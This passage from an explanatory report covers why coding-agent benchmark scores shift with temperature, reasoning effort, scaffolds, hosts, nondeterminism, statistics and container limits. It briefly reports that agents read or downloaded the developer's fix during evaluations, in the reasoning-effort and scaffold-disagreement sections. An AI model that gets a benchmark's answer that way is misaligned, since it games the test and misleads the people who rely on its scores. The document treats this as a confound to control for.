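The extra training seems to have raised the score by more than ten points at the suggested temperatures but lowered it by three at temperature 0. A researcher who set every model to 0 for fairness would therefore conclude that the training had failed. The other two models' scores barely changed between temperatures, so a test on Devstral-2 alone would have suggested that temperature doesn't matter.

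Top-p also limits randomness, but by shortening the list of candidates. The software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and drops the rest. With four candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the first two. Ouyang and colleagues left top-p at 1, which keeps every token, so their results don't show its effect on code.

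### Reasoning effort

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models at several effort levels, using the same prompts and scaffolds throughout. The agents did 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 44 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro. They also repeated the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in a corrected version, without the project's history and with restricted network access, because the history can contain the developer's fix. The table shows four of the models at their lowest and highest reasoning levels in the study, leaving out the option to turn reasoning off:

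| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, original | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.4% → 70.8% | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 65.2% → 74.2% | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 76.4% → 82.0% | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5% → 73.0% | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |

Changing the effort setting can move a model's score by more than twenty points. Higher effort raised GPT-5.6-luna's score by 45 points on the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks but by only 9 on the corrected ones. Part of the larger gain probably came from the model looking up the answer. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read the developer's fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at its highest effort level. When it could not access the fix, the extra effort did not raise its score.

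The agents attempted each task once per effort level. With 44 tasks, the 95% interval for a single score is about 14 points either way, so the smaller gains in the last column could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues also found tasks that a model solved at low effort and failed at high effort. In a follow-up with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict, so they are weak evidence that extra effort harms a model on particular tasks.

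The names of the levels don't match across models either. "High" is the second highest of the levels that Sun and colleagues tested for GPT-5.6 models, but it is the lowest reasoning level of GLM-5.2. Two models that both ran at "high" may therefore have done quite different amounts of reasoning. Turning reasoning off can also make runs more expensive. On a set of tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level, it made 21.5 calls on average with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with reasoning off cost over four times as much.

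A team that doesn't set the reasoning effort gets the default, which may come from the scaffold rather than the model's provider. Weinberger and Hozez found that the version of DeepSeek Harness they tested turned on heavy reasoning for every ordinary request. When they added software that controlled the effort, Claude Sonnet 5 still passed all 15 runs, at a quarter of the cost.

### Context limits and interfaces

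When a long coding session exceeds the model's context limit, the software has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which is called compaction. The limit also matters before the session reaches it, because the code an agent has read, the results of its commands and its own earlier reasoning all share the same space.

Scaffold settings can change a model's score substantially, as OpenAI found on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model has to learn by playing. The official software dropped the model's private reasoning after every move, and the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with that software and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. The effect may be smaller on code, because a coding agent can often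 recover by rereading a file. OpenAI also has an interest in showing its model at its best. But a coding scaffold can also drop reasoning and old messages, and a paper that gives only the model's name doesn't report whether its scaffold did.

The programming interface often determines whether the model keeps its reasoning. OpenAI offers an older interface, Chat Completions, and a newer one, Responses, which can carry reasoning over from one step to the next. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench from the newer interface, with the same prompt and set-up. Epoch AI describes the gain as up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it means percentage points or a relative gain, which on a score of 60% would be only 1.8 points. Either way, the gain is as large as many of the improvements that papers report for new methods. According to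 Epoch AI, the model developer MiniMax found a much larger gap, 23 points, between two interfaces on tau-bench, a customer-service test.

Interfaces also change over time. From GPT-6.2 on, the Responses interface discards earlier reasoning if the scaffold edits earlier parts of the conversation, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that this can make answers worse. A scaffold that makes such edits might therefore do well with one model and worse with its successor, even if the scaffold itself has not changed.

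### Hosting providers and open weights

Developers of open-weight models publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so any company with suitable computers can host it. Epoch AI tested whether the choice of host matters by running several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, averaging four runs. It also ran one model, GLM-4.6, on the retail part of tau-bench. Scores differed between providers for every model, and Epoch AI found several causes:

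- Some providers rejected requests because too many were arriving, and Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if it still had no answer after up to three retries.
- Others returned empty or cut-off answers, in some cases because they allowed less text than they advertised.
- Through one provider, gpt-oss 120B scored the same at all three effort levels, because the effort setting never arrived.

Such faults affected newer models more than established ones. The tests were a science quiz and a simulated customer-service desk, so they don't show how much a coding score would change. A coding agent might recover from a rejected request by retrying, but it also makes dozens of calls per task, so a faulty host has more chances to spoil the run. The gaps are also larger than they would be in Epoch AI's published scores, because the tests counted failed requests as wrong answers, while Epoch AI normally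 clears such errors before publishing.

Hosts also differ in numerical precision, the number of digits kept in each calculation. A host can store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which makes rounding coarser. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of processors can noticeably change a model's answers, even when the software always picks the most likely token. The problem is worst for reasoning models, because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought.

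Open weights solve the problems of silent updates and retirement, since anyone who keeps the files can run the same model years later. A paper still has to report the temperature, effort, precision and serving software, because the weights don't determine them. The largest open models also need more hardware than many research groups own, so those groups have to use the hosts that Epoch AI tested.

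### Why identical requests give different code

At any temperature above 0, the software picks tokens partly at random, so different answers to the same request are no surprise. Ouyang and colleagues measured how different they are. They sent ChatGPT 829 programming problems from three benchmarks, five times each, and ran the resulting programs on the benchmarks' tests. The table shows the share of problems for which there was no test on which all five programs gave the same output:

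| Benchmark | Problems | Temperature 1 (default) | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS (sample) | 500 | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.6% | 18.3% |

This measure is strict, because one program that differs from the other four can be enough to break the agreement. But for 39.6% of the HumanEval problems at the default temperature, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none. Average correctness hardly changed with temperature. On CodeContests, programs passed an average of 16% of tests at temperature 1 and 15% at temperature 0. So the average can stay steady while individual answers change a great deal.

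At temperature 0 the software no longer picks at random, but its answers can still vary because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1230 twice gives 1230, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to servers that process several users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the processors split up long sums and therefore the rounding.

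The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Bjarnason and colleagues show how such a split can affect whether a coding agent solves a task. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B was asked to change how Django divides long lists into pages. The outputs matched for 93 tokens, then the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked only in the file it had predicted it would need, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved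 the task.

Thinking Machines Lab also built a fix that makes the processors add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the fix, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds, and the standard software took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for hosting open models. Researchers can use these tools only if they host the model themselves, and a different processor or software version may still change the answers.

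An identical rerun helps others check a result, but it doesn't make the score more representative. If the Django agent always begins with "Let me search", it will fail that task every time, even though a trivial change to the prompt might have led it to pass.

Studies can also underestimate the variation if they collect several answers from a single request, which some interfaces allow. Ouyang and colleagues generated five programs for each CodeContests problem at temperature 0. The five programs had no output in common for only 1.2% of problems when they came from a single request, but for 43.6% when they came from separate requests.

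### How far a score moves between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical run falls from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reliably reduce the standard deviation.

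With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same system will differ by up to about 4 points in 95% of cases. A new method that beats its baseline by 3 points, with one run each, may therefore be no better. If a team reports the best of ten runs, that score will on average be about 2.3 points above the system's true rate. Compared with a single run of the baseline, the system will then look about 2.3 points better on average, even if the two are equally good.

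Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* *(2026)*, a benchmark for building web applications, ran each commercial model it tested three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.001 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, but each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs. Fable 5's score varied by only 0.004, so one model's error margin may not apply to another. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation.

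An agent's overall score can stay almost the same across repeated runs while its results on many individual tasks change. In *AgentLens* *(2026)*, GLM-5.1 ran the same coding evaluation five times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. It passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. For someone who wants to rely on an agent without checking its work, the share of tasks it solves every time may matter more than its average score. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average in a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

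### The margin of error for one score

Suppose a system resolves 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. If the 500 tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar tasks, the standard error of a share p measured on N tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 2.05 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, in each direction, so it runs from 66% to 74%. If researchers drew many such sets of 500 tasks and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true rate for the whole pool.

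This interval is often too wide for comparing two systems, because it includes the luck of drawing hard or easy tasks. When both systems attempt the same tasks, they share most of that luck. A paired test uses this by looking only at the tasks on which they disagree. Say system A resolves 350 of the 500 tasks and system B resolves 335:

| | B resolves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A resolves the task | 310 | 40 |
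| A fails | 25 | 125 |

The systems agree on 435 tasks, which say nothing about which one is better. If neither were better, each of the other 65 tasks would be equally likely to go to A or to B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for results of this kind, measures how far the split is from even:

(40 − 25)²/(40 + 25) ≈ 3.46

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so the p-value of A's 3-point lead is about 0.06. An exact coin-toss calculation gives about 0.08. Both are above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Readers who had only the two totals and treated the task sets as separate would get a p-value of about 0.31. The paired test makes much better use of the same runs, but it needs task-by-task results, which readers can't recover from two percentages.

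A p-value of 0.06 doesn't show that the systems are equally good. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from just below zero to about 6 points, so A could be well ahead. The 65 disagreements don't show that the systems differ in ability, either. Two runs of one system would disagree on about as many tasks if its score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, which is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

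Leads of nearly the same size can have quite different p-values. Dan and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in three scaffolds, OpenCode, mini-swe-agent and Pi, on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. OpenCode beat Pi by 1.7 points, solving 17 tasks that Pi failed and failing 6 that Pi solved, for a p-value of 0.03. Mini-swe-agent beat Pi by 1.6 points, solving 20 tasks that Pi failed and failing 10 that Pi solved, for a p-value of 0.10. The results of mini-swe-agent and Pi differed on more tasks, so chance could more easily produce a lead of that size. Even the 0.03 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dan and colleagues made nine such comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck.

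### What more runs can and cannot fix

The margin of 4 points on a score of 70% combines two kinds of uncertainty. The same system might score higher or lower if run again on the same tasks, and a different set of 500 tasks might have been easier or harder. Averaging several runs reduces only the first kind.

The two parts add up as variances, which are squared standard deviations. A standard error of 2.05 points gives a total variance of 4.2. If the system varies by 1.5 points between runs, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the runs account for 2.25 of it and the choice of tasks for the other 1.95. Averaging R runs divides the 2.25 by R and leaves the 1.95 alone:

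| Runs averaged on the same 500 tasks | 95% margin either way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 2.7 points |

Running 500 tasks three times costs as much as running 1,500 different tasks once, and the larger set would reduce the margin to about 2.3 points. More tasks, if good ones exist, are therefore a better use of the money for estimating how well a system handles this kind of task in general, while repeated runs are better for finding out only which of two systems does better on these particular 500 tasks.

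Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each system needs to detect a given difference in scores. If scores vary by 1.5 points between runs, it takes about 9 runs per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference at the 0.05 threshold. A 1-point difference takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Dan and colleagues paid about $2.90 per task in Claude Code. At that price, 9 runs of 500 tasks cost about $13,000 per system, and 36 runs cost about $52,000. A single run may be enough to show a 10-point difference, so a cheap experiment is often enough to test a claim of a large difference.

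The calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but SWE-bench tasks come from 12 Python projects that the benchmark's builders selected. A model's familiarity with a project also tends to improve its results on all of that project's tasks. The true margin for software in general is therefore wider than 4 points, and repeating runs on the same projects can't show how much wider.

More runs can't correct an error that affects every run in the same way. Ten runs through a host that never received the effort setting would give a precise average for the wrong effort level. More runs also can't correct for weak tests, contamination or a temperature that suits one model and not the other.

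## The scaffold around the model and the machines it runs on

Repeated runs of a system usually share one scaffold and one set of machines, and researchers disagree about how much these affect the score. In some published comparisons, the same model's scores differed by ten, twenty or nearly fifty points between two scaffolds, while several controlled experiments from 2026 found hardly any difference.

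### What a scaffold decides

Before each of the model's replies, the scaffold assembles the model's input from standing instructions, tool descriptions and some or all of the earlier conversation. It may shorten a command's output before passing it to the model. If a reply is malformed or a command hangs, the scaffold may report the error, try again or stop. It also enforces any limits on steps, time and text.

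Scaffolds differ a lot in the tools they give the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares their source code and counts 35 tools that the model can call in SWE-agent and none in Aider, where the user steers the work.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the SWE-bench team's minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, beside Claude Code, which Anthropic sells as a finished product for its own models:

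| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One, which runs terminal commands | Separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, as well as a terminal |
| Opening text sent with every step | About 800 tokens | About 16,600 tokens |
| When the conversation gets too long | The run ends | The scaffold compacts the older part and carries on |

Each step sends the whole history again, so over 100 steps the opening text alone comes to 1.66 million tokens in Claude Code and 80,000 in mini-SWE-agent. The simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, can still use more tokens overall if it takes more steps. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it took 141 steps on hard tasks, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

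Studies that use the same scaffold can set different limits for it. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) gives mini-SWE-agent 250 steps and two hours per task. In *SWE-Serve*, Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) allow it 350 steps and three and a half hours per task, and two minutes per command. Dan and colleagues set no limit on steps but allow only 50 minutes per task and 30 seconds per command. A test suite that takes a minute would finish under the limits in *SWE-Serve*, but under Dan and colleagues' limits the scaffold would kill it unless the model ran it in the background.

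### Gaps of ten points and more

Epoch AI calls the scaffold the biggest single influence on performance. It reports that switching the scaffold alone changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI also significantly upgraded the scaffold for its own evaluations in February 2026, according to its SWE-bench Verified page.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in Scale AI's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that the scores of six leading models spanned only 4.9 points in the standard scaffold, about half of Opus 4.5's gain from switching to Claude Code. They argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model.

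The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project runs agents on nine benchmarks with shared software. On the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL Generalist, the project's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 points apart. The project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), also lists published scores for GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified from a custom set-up, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. For one published o4-mini score on a different coding benchmark, it lists no scaffold.

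Gorinova and colleagues collected nine entries from Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard that all use Claude Opus 4.6. The scores range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode, with error margins of under three points, so chance can't explain the gap. But companies can refine their scaffolds on the benchmark's public tasks before submitting a score, so the best entries may overstate how much their scaffolds would help elsewhere.

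### Running the same model in several scaffolds

In the second half of 2026, several teams ran the comparison themselves, with one model, one set of tasks and two or more scaffolds.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a successor to Terminal-Bench. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the vendors' own scaffolds with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 tasks, with two attempts at each. Contamination is unlikely because 61 of the tasks came from a company's private code and 19 from recent programming contests. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on the 642 repaired tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Liu and Han used 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for their largest comparison.

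| Study | Model | Tasks | Comparison | Gap in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | MiniMax M2.5 | 50 | OpenCode over Goose | 8.0 (0.0 to 18.0) |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50 | OpenCode over Goose | 2.0 (−8.0 to 12.0) |
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | Vendor's scaffold over neutral | −1.25 (−10.0 to 7.5) |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | 80 | Vendor's scaffold over neutral | 1.25 (−4.4 to 6.9) |
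| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 642 | Pi over mini-SWE-agent | 0.9 (−0.9 to 2.8) |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 642 | OpenCode over Pi | 1.7 (0.3 to 3.2) |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | 642 | OpenCode over Pi | 7.5 (4.7 to 10.2) |
| Liu and Han | Average of four models | Up to 445 | Claude Code over mini-SWE-agent | 0.2 (−0.9 to 1.2) |

(Liu and Han's interval is a 90% one and the others are 95%. The rows for Dan and colleagues give the widest gap for each model.)

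The interval for Vats and Golev's MiniMax results runs from no difference to 18 points, so their results don't show that the scaffolds are equally good. But Liu and Han's interval rules out an average difference of more than about a point between the simplest and most elaborate scaffolds they tested.

Williams and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with the vendors' scaffolds on 53 tasks involving software for serving language models, with three attempts per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code. The larger gap was nine attempts out of 159, too few to show that Claude Code is worse, but neither model showed the advantage one might expect from a scaffold built by its own vendor. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the vendors' scaffolds weren't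 obviously better than METR's default ones either.

### What a rerun changes

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then reran many of the combinations unchanged, a control that most of these studies lack. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks (the median over pairs of runs). Rerunning the same combination also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

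Comparing scaffolds on a single run can mislead. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other on the first run over the larger task set. On the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

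Changing the scaffold often affected cost more than accuracy. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, though GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every scaffold. In Liu and Han's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

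Vats and Golev report a much larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. I doubt that figure because Goose's count for Qwen works out to about 750 tokens per turn. That is less than mini-SWE-agent's opening text alone, even though Goose is a heavier scaffold that loads a list of the project's files in advance. Goose's counter probably leaves out text resent at each turn. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap.

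### Why the results disagree

Some of the large gaps come from comparing numbers that different people produced. Opus 4.5's 45.9% comes from Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, which describes running models on SWE-Bench Pro in SWE-agent. The 55.4% appears as a self-reported score in a chart by Quesma (2026). Zhang and colleagues took both numbers from Morph (2026), a company that offers a search tool for coding agents.

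Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists Opus 4.5 at 51.6% in SWE-agent and 50.2% in mini-SWE-agent. If the 51.6% is right, two evaluators got scores 5.7 points apart with nominally the same model and scaffold, and Claude Code's lead over SWE-agent shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.8. Network access may account for some of the remaining lead. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access and blocked the network because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the developer's fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

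Faults in how a scaffold connects to the benchmark or the model can also look like differences in quality. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with minimal connecting software and 73.4% with the full version. In their own experiment, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and all but one failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with the limit lowering OpenCode's score but could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

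#### Stronger models and larger context windows

Epoch AI says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, and some evidence supports this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in a vendor scaffold. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and 76.2%, respectively. The vendor-scaffold scores come from the vendors, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the Opus 4.5 one.

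Weaker models don't always vary more between scaffolds. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* (2026) gives results for several models in SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by 1.2 points between scaffolds and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 7.6, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's varied by only 0.7, although its SWE-agent score was among the lowest on the list.

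High scores also make gaps between scaffolds look smaller. Kimi K3's scores in Pi and OpenCode differed by only 1.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but it failed 26 tasks in Pi and 15 in OpenCode, which is a large difference for anyone who has to deal with the failures. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, however, the models solved only about three quarters of the tasks, so a vendor's scaffold had plenty of room to improve the results but didn't.

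Longer context windows probably explain part of the change. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept one scaffold but changed how it behaved as the context filled up, shortening old tool results and responding when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context window of only 20,480 tokens, the agent fully solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. Dan and colleagues gave their models a million tokens, so their scaffolds rarely had to choose what to drop.

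#### Too few tasks

Liu and Han calculate that an experiment on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. An experiment on 445 tasks would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. Chance can therefore produce some of the medium-sized gaps in small studies and hide real differences.

The gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are too large to come from variation between runs. A 34-point difference on 50 tasks is 17 tasks, and two runs of one system would almost never differ by that much. More likely, the general-purpose scaffold is poor at repairing repositories. These results show that a bad match between scaffold and task can halve a score, but they provide little evidence about the choice between two good coding scaffolds.

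#### Effects that cancel out

An average can also hide gains and losses that offset each other. In Arjmandi's experiment, Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower in the vendor's scaffold than in the neutral one on the 61 repository tasks, but 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks, these differences nearly cancel, giving the −1.25 in the table. If half the tasks had been contest tasks, the vendor's scaffold would have been about seven points ahead. The two scaffolds would tie at about 28% contest tasks, compared with 24% in Arjmandi's set.

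The evidence for that split is weaker than it looks, because Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results and the interval for the contest tasks runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points. GPT-5.5 didn't show the same pattern, since it solved every contest task in both scaffolds.

Which scaffold gives better results can also depend on the model. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents handle constraints, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 27.7 points lower in the scaffold Cline than in OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in OpenCode on both runs but only 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent, although OpenCode did worst with Qwen3.8-27B. Testing only one of these models would therefore have led to a wrong general conclusion about OpenCode.

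#### How much of the difference belongs to the model

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimates from SWE-bench Verified results that models account for 53% of the differences in ability between systems, scaffolds for 38% and particular pairings of the two for 9%. Dan and colleagues report only 0.3% for scaffolds, but that is a share of all the variation in whether an attempt succeeds, most of which comes from task difficulty and chance differences between runs. If you count only the variation that comes from models, scaffolds and pairings, their shares are about 80%, 9% and 11%.

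The remaining gap between 38% and 9% is smaller, and the first figure is uncertain. The interval for the scaffold's share in *Model or Scaffold?* is 2% to 39%. The public results also include older scaffolds with very different designs, whereas Dan and colleagues compared three current ones.

Neither estimate settles Zhang and colleagues' claim, which is about models of similar ability. In Dan and colleagues' data, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are the closest in ability. Kimi was ahead by 1.9 points in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 in OpenCode, and GLM was ahead by 0.6 in Pi. Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 0.9 to 1.7 points, about as much as changing the model did. Zhang and colleagues may be right that the scaffold can change the order of two close models, but here it did so because the effects of the scaffold and the model were both small.

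### Memory

An agent's commands run inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a set share of a computer's memory and processors. The agent may install packages or run a large test suite there, so two agents with different amounts of memory face different tasks.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the containers. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded that amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

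Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings:

| Resources per task | Failures from infrastructure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed the task anyway. Beyond that, it let agents solve tasks in ways they otherwise couldn't. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other language models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under a tight or a generous limit. The memory limit can therefore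 favour one language model over another.

The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each and found that the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. That gap could be due to chance, but the score rose with each increase in memory, which makes a small real effect more likely.

Epoch AI also thinks the environment usually matters little unless something is broken or the agent can cheat. But Gorinova and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company AI21 of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs. In that analysis, container resources, how the runs were organised and random seeds all materially changed the pass rate with the model and scaffold held fixed. Gorinova and colleagues don't give the size of each effect, so the analysis doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 1.54 points.

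Anthropic advises evaluators to specify both a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher limit for each task. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points until the set-ups are documented and matched. That is a reasonable rule for Terminal-Bench, though the six-point difference shows that a three-point threshold is sometimes too low.

### Time limits

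Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes. With Opus 4.8, the neutral scaffold hit this limit in 32 of 160 runs and the vendor's scaffold in one, partly because the neutral scaffold was slower. The grader tested whatever patch existed when time ran out, and 11 of the 32 passed.

The original plan counted every timeout as a failure. Under that rule, the neutral scaffold's score would drop from 50.0% to 43.1%, and the vendor's scaffold, at 48.8%, would lead by nearly six points instead of trailing by one. Both rules are defensible. The rule that gives 50.0% measures whether the agent produced a correct patch, while the original rule measures whether it finished the job in time.

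The choice of how to score runs that reach the time limit matters even more for Gemini 3.8 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The model reached the 50-minute limit in 78 runs, and 65 of those still passed. If Dan and colleagues had counted those 65 as failures, its score would have been 84.8% instead of 94.9%. In Williams and colleagues' main results, by contrast, only 42 of 1,749 attempts failed because they reached a limit, so their generous limits probably had little effect.

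Time limits also make scores depend on how quickly the provider's servers respond. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day and suspects that busy servers are the reason, but it hasn't measured the effect.

### Faults in the container

Some failures come from the setup of the hardware or software rather than from limits on the agent's time or memory. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that on computers with many processors, one test-running program started up to 128 parallel workers on small test files and crashed without running any tests, so a correct patch could fail. In their comparison of scaffolds, agents using Pi and OpenCode ran a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, than the grader did. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the software with the wrong copy, and the grader crashed on it. Those attempts count as failures,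 though the scaffolds' tools and instructions did not cause them.

In Arjmandi's study of about 800 runs, the first round of grading produced 85 errors because a disk was full. Arjmandi cleared the disk and graded 114 suspect runs again, which left no grading errors. Recording the original errors as failed patches would have mislabeled roughly one run in ten.

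## What papers leave out, and what happened when others repeated them

Readers can allow for a short time limit or an outdated snapshot only if the paper mentions it. Several research groups have counted how often papers omit such details, and a few teams have rerun published experiments.

### What the papers omit

Angermeir and colleagues reviewed 85 papers from 2024 that experimented with LLMs, 78 from ICSE and seven from the International Conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE). Of these, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had artefacts too incomplete to repair. Many papers also left out details that can change a score. Eight identified the model only by a term like "LLM" or "ChatGPT". The prompts appeared in 50 papers, the temperature in 29, and other sampling settings such as top-p in 14, while 22 explained how they dealt with the context limit.

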